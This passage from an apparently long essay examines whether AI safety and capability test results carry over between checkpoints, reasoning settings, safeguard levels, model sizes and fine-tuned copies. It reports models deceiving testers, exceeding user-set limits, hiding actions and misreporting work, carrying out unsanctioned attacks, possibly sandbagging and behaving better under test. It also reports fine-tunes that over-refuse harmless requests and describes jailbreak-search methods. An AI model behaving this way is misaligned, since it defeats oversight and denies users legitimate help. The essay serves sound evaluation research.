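A gap of this size would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The counts do not show that the checkpoints are equivalent either, because the 90% interval for the difference, by the approximate formula for separate runs, goes from −5 to +65 points. That is too wide for an equivalence test with any useful margin. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

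Counting only completed attacks also discards information, because a run that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 2. The number of steps reached in each run would allow a more sensitive comparison, as would results from a second network. Time and cost can help distinguish models too, as the Institute's later tests of OpenAI's models show. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a harder simulated network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, so success rates barely separate the two, but it took longer and cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if Sol made only three attempts, the p-value for its difference from GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 0.002.

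The uncertainty about Mythos Preview hardly matters for some decisions. Three complete attacks in ten runs already prove that the model can complete one, so a developer whose threshold is a single complete attack would have had to act on the earlier checkpoint's result. The uncertainty does matter if the threshold is, for example, half of all runs. After 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 61%, so the earlier checkpoint's result would not have justified any confidence that the model was below that threshold.

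### Results that did not carry forward

OpenAI argued that later training had changed o1 very little, but Anthropic had to argue the opposite about Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in the spring of 2025 and advised against deploying it internally or externally. Anthropic wrote in its system card that it had seen behaviour in that snapshot similar to what Apollo found. It attributed much of the problem to excessive obedience to harmful instructions in the system prompt, and considered it largely fixed in later training.

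The explanation is plausible, since post-training shapes how a model responds to instructions and a few more weeks of it can remove a tendency as well as create one. It can also be checked, because Anthropic named a specific cause. If Anthropic is right, the final model should resist harmful system prompts that the snapshot obeyed, and it should deceive less often in Apollo's scenarios. The strongest evidence would be a repeat of Apollo's tests on the final model. A developer's account of a fix deserves at least as much scrutiny as a claim that nothing changed, because the developer wants to release the model and the last independent result was a reason not to.

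Apollo's finding is useful even if the fix worked completely. It shows that one plausible course of post-training can make this base model seriously deceptive, which is a reason to test later versions of the model for deception.

Capability results for a preview may also not hold for the released model. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The preview scored about 76%, and about 88% with far more computation. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, ARC Prize tested it on the same benchmark, where it scored about 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for use in products.

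A customer who relied on the preview's score would have expected far too much of the released model, while a safety tester who made the same mistake would have erred on the side of caution, at least on tasks like these puzzles. We can't tell from the scores how much of the drop came from the model itself, because the preview also used much more computation per puzzle. To find out, someone would have to run the released model with as much computation per puzzle as the preview used.

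### Later versions that got worse

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026 suggests that an older version's results are not a safe estimate of a newer model's behaviour. They look safe because developers expect each version to improve on the one before.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the GPT-6.1 launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the new model as better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and its explanations of what it had done were less reliable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model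 sometimes failed to disclose actions it had or had not taken.

The improvement and the regression may have been connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra showed less "laziness", meaning it gave up less often before finishing a task. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist "even when it hits friction". A missing permission and a failing program are both obstacles to finishing a task, so training a model to keep going when a program fails could plausibly make it less likely to respect limits on its permissions. This is only a hypothesis, and OpenAI said that it would investigate the cause.

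GPT-6 Astra was not a very reassuring baseline. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute, which placed OpenAI's models in simulated hacking exercises without their usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software the target depends on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests. Some runs included an explicit warning that anything not listed was out of bounds. The Institute's exercise and OpenAI's internal tests measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

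OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests, and Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

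The adjustment to refusals produced yet another variant, so a jailbreak score from before the change no longer describes the model that shipped. The adjustment could also lower scores on capability tests that count refusals as wrong answers. The GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on the biology tests that OpenAI uses for its High threshold. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that the models underperformed deliberately. The drop could also reflect lost knowledge, extra refusals or noise, and each explanation has different implications for safety.

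GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, which complicates the comparison of their alignment scores. A model that recognizes tests more often may behave better in them than in ordinary use, so the two models could score equally even if the newer one behaves worse in ordinary use. Ten days after the card came out, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported mostly negative reactions from users, who found the model brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. These reactions are anecdotal, but they come from ordinary use.

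OpenAI had reported a similar regression a year earlier. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* cites figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for StrongReject, a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests. The score fell from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, which means the failure rate rose about fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%.

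### How far scores move between versions

A tester who wants to set a margin for untested checkpoints needs to know how much scores typically change between checkpoints. Most public figures compare released versions, often months apart, rather than neighbouring checkpoints from a single training run, but they are still a useful guide to what further training can do. An OpenAI addendum on sensitive conversations compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. OpenAI also measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra refuse when someone uses a jailbreak to get help with hacking. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* covers attacks that try to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy.

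| Versions | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August and October 2025 | Safe responses on mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5, August and October 2025 | Safe responses on emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5, August and October 2025 | Safe responses on intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5, August and October 2025 | Safe responses on violent crime | 78.2% | 83.4% |
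| GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant | Resistance to known jailbreaks | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Refusals of hacking jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Successful extraction of reasoning | 54.0% | 0.2% |

The two versions of GPT-5 are seven weeks apart. Scores rose by 65 and 47 points on mental health and emotional reliance, the subjects of the addendum, and by 5 or 6 points on the two other measures in the table. This fits the idea that post-training strongly changes the behavior the developer is targeting and has smaller effects elsewhere. If so, a developer who knows what an update was meant to change can tell which old results are certainly out of date, but cannot be sure that the rest still hold, as the GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 regressions show.

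The tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August version launched. OpenAI was able to run them on that version afterwards because it still had the old model, and it did so. Keeping old checkpoints lets a developer find out whether a newly discovered problem is new or was already there but unmeasured.

Safeguards and propensities can also move in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing people who wanted help with hacking, yet it carried out unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often in the Institute's simulations. Calling the newer model "safer" or "less safe" overall would have been wrong about either its safeguards or its propensities. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to jailbreaks in general, but almost completely resistant to the extraction of its reasoning. OpenAI had changed the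 surrounding safeguards as well as the model, so that improvement cannot be attributed to the model's weights alone.

These changes are large compared with the 0.14-point difference in overall accuracy that Kübler and colleagues found when they ran an unchanged model twice. They are also a biased sample, because companies publish comparisons when they have an improvement to announce or a problem to explain, and uneventful updates attract less attention. The table therefore shows how much scores can change but is a poor guide to how much they usually change. Anyone setting a margin for a particular model would do better to measure several of its checkpoints.

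### Testing several snapshots

Some developers now test several snapshots during training as well as the release candidates. Anthropic describes doing this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and in later ones. It based its final judgement on the results for the release candidates and the trend across snapshots.

The trend in scores across snapshots helps support the third premise. If a score has stayed within two points over the last four snapshots, a large jump in the final week of similar training is unlikely. If it has been rising by three points a week, the developer can allow for another three-point rise or wait for the final model. A sudden drop in a behavioural score also points to the stage of training that caused it, which makes the problem easier to fix. These uses of the trend fail if the last stage of training differs in kind from earlier stages, for example because the developer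 adds new refusal data just before release.

If five snapshots all have a true success rate of 15% on 200 hacking tasks, the highest of their five scores will average about 18% through luck alone. Reporting the highest score is therefore a cautious choice for a dangerous capability. The same effect is harmful when a developer picks the release candidate with the fewest safety failures, because part of that candidate's lead is probably luck. A second test with new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

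How hard it is to repeat a test on another checkpoint depends mostly on whether the test needs people. On the Institute's harder network, a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Twelve runs would cost about $2,000, and 50 runs of each of two checkpoints, which might be enough to tell them apart, would cost about $16,800. These sums are trivial for a large developer, and the runs can be done in parallel. For o1's human testing, by contrast, OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare the models' answers with those of specialists, six more experts work with the model over a week, and nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics question a version without safety training. Repeating all of that for five snapshots would take five times as much expert work, and few people have the necessary expertise.

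The tests that OpenAI did not repeat on the final o3-mini were, not by coincidence, the ones that relied on people. A sensible compromise is to run every automated test on the final checkpoint and bring the experts back only if those scores change by more than an agreed amount. This works only if the automated tests respond to the same changes the experts would notice. That seems achievable for hacking, because a simulated network resembles the real task. It is harder for the problems that red teamers find by improvising, because nobody had thought to write a test for them beforehand.

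## Sizes, reasoning settings and safeguards within one family

Besides producing successive checkpoints, developers offer several variants of a model at once. A customer can often choose between a large and a small model, or between a quick answer and long reasoning, and a vetted customer may get looser safeguards than the public. The less two variants have in common, the more evidence it takes to apply a result from one to the other.

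### The same weights with more computation

Some OpenAI models have a "pro" setting, which uses the same weights but more parallel computation before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the safety results for gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of that generation, "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro, and OpenAI did not repeat those tests. The company did, however, test the pro setting separately on biology, because parallel computation can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

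This is a sensible use of the fourth premise, since a small gain matters more when the threshold is close. However, the extra measurements could hardly have changed the safeguards, because OpenAI had already decided, as a precaution, to treat gpt-5-thinking as High in both settings. Only a pro result near the next threshold, Critical, would have made a difference.

Shared weights are not enough to support the claim about safety results. Suppose a model gives a prohibited answer to 2% of difficult requests, and a pro setting generates eight independent answers and returns one of them. If it picks at random, users still get a prohibited answer 2% of the time. If it always picks the most detailed answer, and prohibited answers are more detailed than refusals, the rate rises to 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. If it returns a refusal when any of the eight answers is a refusal, the rate is practically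 zero. A modest sample of answers from the pro setting would show which case applies.

More reasoning can also change how well a safeguard works. In a chapter added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that automated monitors generally detect more when they have longer reasoning from the model to read. A developer who tested a monitor only at high effort would overestimate how well it works at low effort, so low effort is the cautious setting for this test.

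### The dispute over pro settings

OpenAI had released o3-pro, the equivalent setting for its earlier o3 model, without a system card. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the document is called a *system* card precisely because more than the model matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. The GPT-5 card largely meets this objection, because OpenAI states which tests it did not repeat and why.

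In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should run its preparedness tests only on the pro setting, except for tests with time pressure. These tests are meant to find the most that a system can do, so the strongest setting is the natural one to test. But pro costs much more to run, and the money may be better spent on harder tests or more repetitions. That objection is reasonable for a model far from any threshold, but weaker for one that OpenAI itself describes as "on the cusp".

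The dispute returned with GPT-5.4 Pro, which the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover. When someone pointed the critics to OpenAI's explanation in the GPT-5 card, they accepted that the company had considered the problem before. But they said outsiders could not verify whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed separate biology tests too, or whether OpenAI had run some privately. Outsiders can roughly approximate a pro setting by querying the ordinary model many times and asking a model to choose the best answer. They cannot reproduce OpenAI's version exactly because OpenAI's API does not expose the model's full reasoning.

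For the next release, OpenAI qualified the claim. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it "generally" treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and that it tests Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. It published three biology comparisons in full:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's level of concern |
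|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | a jump of 30% between models |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

Pro gained about 7 points over GPT-5.5 in biochemistry, about 3 in DNA design, and none in protein binding, where GPT-5.5 had almost no successes. None of these results reached a level of concern, but how close the biochemistry result came depends on how one reads the rule's 30% threshold. OpenAI counts the threshold in percentage points, so Pro's rise of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking falls far below it. As a relative increase, the same rise is 27%, just under the threshold.

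OpenAI tests hands-on biological knowledge with 60 multiple-choice laboratory questions. The warning threshold is 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. Without credit for refusals, GPT-5.5 scored below 80% and Pro scored 81.67%, or 49 correct answers against the experts' 48. A one-question lead is well within chance. How refusals are counted matters more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that a later model scored 84.1% when refusals count as successes, and that GPT-5.5 scored higher. By that count, GPT-5.5 was above the threshold without the pro setting.

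Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, accepted proxies in most cases but objected that OpenAI's comparisons leave out GPT-5.4 Pro. In biochemistry, only 1.35 points of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking appear at the ordinary setting, and the other 7 or so come from extra computation. A GPT-5.4 Pro score of 38% would mean that the new generation barely improved on the old one, while a score of 32% would mean that the new model makes much better use of extra computation, which would be worth knowing before the next release.

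OpenAI did not run its capture-the-flag hacking challenges on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. Repeating them would have taught OpenAI little, but a saturated test cannot show the limit of what Pro can do. A harder test gives better evidence. In that test, GPT-5.5 searched for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, using a harness that ran many lines of investigation in parallel. The model sustained searches over several days and found credible leads, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI did not run this test in the pro setting, but it is still relevant to Pro because it already used heavy parallel computation.

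Testers can also estimate how much parallel attempts might help by comparing success in one attempt with success in several. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in a single attempt 66.7% of the time on average, and it solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. A system that ran five separate attempts and always recognized a success would therefore score about 90%, give or take 13 points. The formula for independent attempts gives 99.6%, but it assumes that every task is equally hard. Results also kept improving up to the Institute's limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the tests did not establish a maximum.

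For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted many results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. This helps users who choose their own setting, but a curve measured with one agent may not hold when several work together. OpenAI also introduced an "ultra" setting that coordinates four agents by default. R&D World reports that, on one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 as a single model and 91.9 in ultra mode. GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0, so switching to ultra mode raised the score almost four times as much as upgrading from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

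ARC Prize found a far larger gap, about 37 points, between two scores for the same model weights. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The lower score is the right one for comparing companies, and the higher one for judging what Astra can do.

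### The same weights behind different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, the stricter of which applies to Fable. Anthropic covers both in a single system card. Capability results for the underlying model apply to both, because both contain the same knowledge. If a helpful-only version can find a flaw in a program, so can the model behind Fable, even if Fable's safeguards would stop most users from using it that way.

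Results that depend on the safeguards do not carry over between Fable and Mythos, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed, how often a classifier blocks a legitimate request, and any score that testers obtained with one product's system prompt. Still, an attack that gets through Fable's stricter protection would probably get through Mythos's too, but an attack that fails against Fable may well succeed against Mythos.

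Propensity is harder to classify. Anthropic's inference about misaligned behaviour, from Mythos 5 to Fable 5, is reasonable as long as the same model produces the answers, but Fable 5 can pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. If the safeguards flag a share *f* of requests, and the two models misbehave at rates *m* and *o*, users see misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − *f*)*m* + *f* × *o*,

with each rate measured on the requests that the model actually receives. When the safeguards flag few requests, the result for Mythos is a good guide to ordinary use of Fable. It is a poor guide to conversations about hacking or pathogens, where the safeguards may flag most requests.

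The same effect can lower capability scores when a customer tests the product rather than the underlying model. If the model solves 80% of a set of security tasks, but the safeguards divert 10% of the tasks to a fallback model that solves half of them, the customer measures 77%, assuming the diverted tasks are otherwise typical. Both figures are correct, but a safety assessment needs the 80%, because an attacker who gets past the classifier can use the stronger model.

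GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% rate of unsanctioned attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations comes from runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. This is evidence that Astra sometimes attacks systems outside its instructions when nothing intervenes, but it does not measure how often this happens in the public product, which has the classifiers on and mostly handles requests unrelated to hacking. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI also planned to limit the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI says its strengthened protections cover harmful actions caused by the model's own misalignment, as well as misuse by people.

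To find out how much the classifiers help, someone would have to repeat the exercise with them on. A classifier that blocks actions should not normally make attacks more common, so 29.2% is a rough upper limit for the repeated exercise. The model might overstep more often on other tasks, so the limit doesn't apply to them. The figure is most relevant to the trusted testers and OpenAI's staff, if they use the model with fewer restrictions than the public.

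Some safeguards differ between users of the same product. OpenAI trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A red teamer with an ordinary account may therefore see different behaviour from what a flagged user would see, even though both use the same weights. Anyone reporting on Astra's jailbreak resistance should say which kind of account the testers used.

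### What a helpful-only model can bound

Turning off the classifiers leaves the refusal training in the weights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off, but the model refused so many requests in one set of tasks that the refusals limited the analysis. A helpful-only version avoids this problem.

However, a helpful-only version gives an upper bound only if it is at least as capable as the released model, and sometimes it isn't. SecureBio ran five sets of biology questions ten times each on gpt-5-thinking and on a helpful-only version:

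| Test | gpt-5-thinking | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 37.7% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 46.6% |

Refusals were rare or absent on these questions, so refusal training did little to lower the ordinary model's scores. The 10.8-point gap on human pathogens is about eight times what random variation between runs would typically produce. OpenAI's o3 also outscored its helpful-only counterpart on three of the four tests given to both. Training a model not to refuse may have made it somewhat less accurate. Alternatively, the versions may have come from different points in training, since SecureBio labels one gpt-5-thinking version July 13 and the other July 26.

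The helpful-only version was still needed to measure ability on SecureBio's longer tasks, including ones in which the model had to act on its own, because gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one task that involved designing DNA fragments. But testing only that version would have underestimated the model's knowledge of pathogens, so the cautious approach is to test both and use the higher score on each test.

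Later assessments do something similar. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested both the ordinary model and a version without guardrails, and OpenAI published the results of the strongest configurations. In hacking tests of GPT-5.5, experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the launch version and switched to a version with reduced refusals when the launch version refused. A real attacker could do much the same with a second, less restricted model.

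Results from a helpful-only model can't stand in for the final model's results on propensity tests, because the training that produces a helpful-only model changes the tendencies those tests measure. Apollo Research was right to use a representative checkpoint of the final model when it tested GPT-5.5 for deception. That checkpoint falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A helpful-only version might make such claims more often, if its training rewarded giving users what they ask for, or less often, if the tendency came from a later stage of training that it skipped.

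### Larger and smaller siblings

Models in the same family often have different weights, even when the developer trains them on similar data with similar methods. Testing only the largest model does not give a reliable upper bound for the others, because a smaller one may be better at the task in question.

OpenAI found such a case in the GPT-5 family. It tested gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini on five simulated networks. Without hints, the larger model never succeeded, while the smaller one succeeded twice in 30 attempts on one network. A gap of this size would occur by chance about half the time, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. But with hints, the smaller model broke into that network consistently, while the larger one did so infrequently. The smaller model was also the first that OpenAI had seen solve the hardest network.

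OpenAI thinks the larger model probably scored lower because it typically stopped sooner. If so, the smaller model scored higher without knowing more about hacking, and a harness that made the larger model continue might have reversed the order. A developer who plans to use the largest model's results for a whole family should check that it used its full budget. Both models were far below OpenAI's threshold for concern, so the unexpected result did not affect the decision.

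In the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller models did matter for the decision. OpenAI rated all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, High for both biology and cybersecurity, and noted that no smaller member of a family had been rated High before. Sol scored highest on three of the four biology tests for the High threshold, but Terra scored highest on the laboratory questions, where its 84.1%, mentioned above, was over the 80% line. OpenAI thinks that test may be saturated and that differences on it may be noise, but a developer who wanted to rate Terra below High would still have had to justify discounting its score.

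If the largest model in a family is rated High, the others may or may not be. The developer can apply the same safeguards to all of them, which is cautious but may inconvenience users for no benefit, or it can test each one. The GPT-6.2 models, for example, received different ratings. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology, but only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI has defined as performing like a capable mid-career research engineer.

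Under OpenAI's definition, a model rates Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Sol met this standard but fell short of a lower rating in a different field, so "slightly weaker than Astra" would have been a poor summary of its abilities. However, the ratings do not show whether the two models differ by a few points on either side of a threshold or by a great deal.

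Size is an even worse guide to behaviour. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% falsely. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 22% correctly, but it also gave fewer false answers (26%) because it apparently declined to answer about half the questions. In the August versions of GPT-5.6, 86.5% of Luna's responses to difficult prompts about gore met OpenAI's policy, compared with 76.5% for Sol, the larger model. Luna also scored 6 points higher on sexual content, but Sol led by about 10 points on health questions for clinicians.

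Safeguards can also differ between models in the same family. When OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 preview, it gave Sol and Terra new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity. It tailored each model's protections to that model's capabilities. A jailbreak that these classifiers stop on Sol might therefore succeed on Luna, though the dangerous knowledge Luna could reveal might also be more limited. Evaluators would have to test Luna with its own safeguards to rule out either possibility.

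OpenAI ran one of its more informative behavioural tests on Sol alone. It took real ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used the results to forecast how often Sol would produce prohibited content after release. The forecast for sexual content, for instance, was 0.07% of answers, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. The method is fairly accurate. When OpenAI used it to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. But Luna's scores on prompts about gore and sexual content differ enough from Sol's that a forecast for one model is not reliable for the other.

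### Four generations of Gemma

A family name can also cover several generations of models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested whether each generation of Google's Gemma models, whose weights are public, is at least as safe as the last. The study used an automated search to find jailbreaks for one model from each of four generations, released between 2024 and 2026.

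The search starts from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection, and varies the attack's strategy (such as role-play) and how it encodes the text. A small language model scores each response. In each of 200 rounds, the search keeps the best attack for every combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, and produces new attacks from those. An attack counts as successful if the judge finds that the response is harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds.

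| Share of attacks that succeeded | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the search, average of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Original requests, without the search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Cybercrime, after the search | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation, after the search | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

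Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack, and all three of its runs had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with only three runs per model, the smallest possible p-value for a comparison of two models is 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three completely separate the high results from the low ones. Mitra therefore does not claim statistical significance. An earlier version of the paper gave p-values of about 0.03, which he now attributes to a programming error.

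The original requests provide stronger statistical evidence than the search because there were 400 of them. About 45 succeeded against Gemma 3 and about 21 against Gemma 2. If we treat the requests as independent trials, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. The judge's accuracy is less certain. A larger model checked 46 responses that the judge had labelled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label. The judge could have produced some of the difference by mislabelling responses because of Gemma 3's style of answering.

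The cause of the regression is also unclear. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suggests that the new architecture may have disrupted earlier safety training. He also considers that the training data or methods may have changed, or that the search may find more to exploit in a more capable model. The models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters (individual weights) over the four generations, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of generation.

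The average also hides large changes in the type of weakness. Gemma 4 was the safest overall and almost immune to attacks involving cybercrime, but about half of the misinformation attacks on it still worked. Attacks also rarely transferred between generations. When Mitra replayed attacks from the other three generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5% to 6.7% succeeded on average, compared with 33.7% of the attacks the search had developed for Gemma 3 itself. A developer who checked a new model only against a library of old jailbreaks would have thought Gemma 3 far more secure than it was.

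## What fine-tuning, quantization and distillation do to a measured result

People other than the developer can also change a model. A company might fine-tune a public model to answer its customers' questions, a hobbyist might compress it to fit on a laptop, and a rival might train a smaller model on its answers. The result often keeps part of the original's name, so readers may assume the original's test results still apply. Whether they do depends on what the operation changes and what the test measured.

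### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning often uses a few thousand new examples, and each step adjusts the weights to make those examples more likely. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 4,096, LoRA trains only 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. But the correction applies to every prompt, including prompts unlike any in the new examples. If those examples contain no refusals, the training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse.

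Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data does. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model, both long superseded, but researchers have found the same effect in newer models. In *SafeGene* (2026), Wang, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on ordinary tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

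The size of the effect is hard to predict even for someone who knows exactly how the copy was made. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on 14,624 examples from each of two public question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. The examples included no safety questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. After each pass through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and had another model judge how many they fulfilled.

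Fine-tuning made all four combinations substantially more compliant. But after four passes over Dolly, one Llama copy fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another 82%. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of a single copy also gave different scores. Still, a developer who tests one copy and ships another made the same way could misjudge its compliance by more than a 5-point equivalence margin. Fully describing the change satisfies the argument's second premise, but here it does not provide the margin the third premise requires. The safe course is to test the exact weights that will ship.

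Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but link to versions without "Instruct" in their names. If they used models without assistant training, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all, rather than from losing refusals they once had. The spread between seeds is a problem whichever models they used.

Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmful compliance was much lower than after training on the collections' original answers, and with the Dolly questions it fell at first. So the new content in the original answers seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process itself. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, harmful compliance dropped below the original model's level. The researchers found a safety evaluation mentioned in OpenAI's log and suspect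 that the company had built safeguards into the service. Whether the same data makes a model more or less safe can therefore depend partly on who runs the training.

### Fine-tuned models that people have published

Experiments like these use copies that researchers made themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They used 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total and compared each fine-tuned model with the assistant model from the same family. The table gives the average change in points, where positive numbers mean improvement.

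| Original model | Copies | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The most consistent loss was in knowledge and reasoning. Resistance to harmful requests changed little on average in three of the four families. The Qwen3-1.7B copies became far more likely to refuse harmless requests, which could make the product useless. Testing only for harmful answers would have missed this change.

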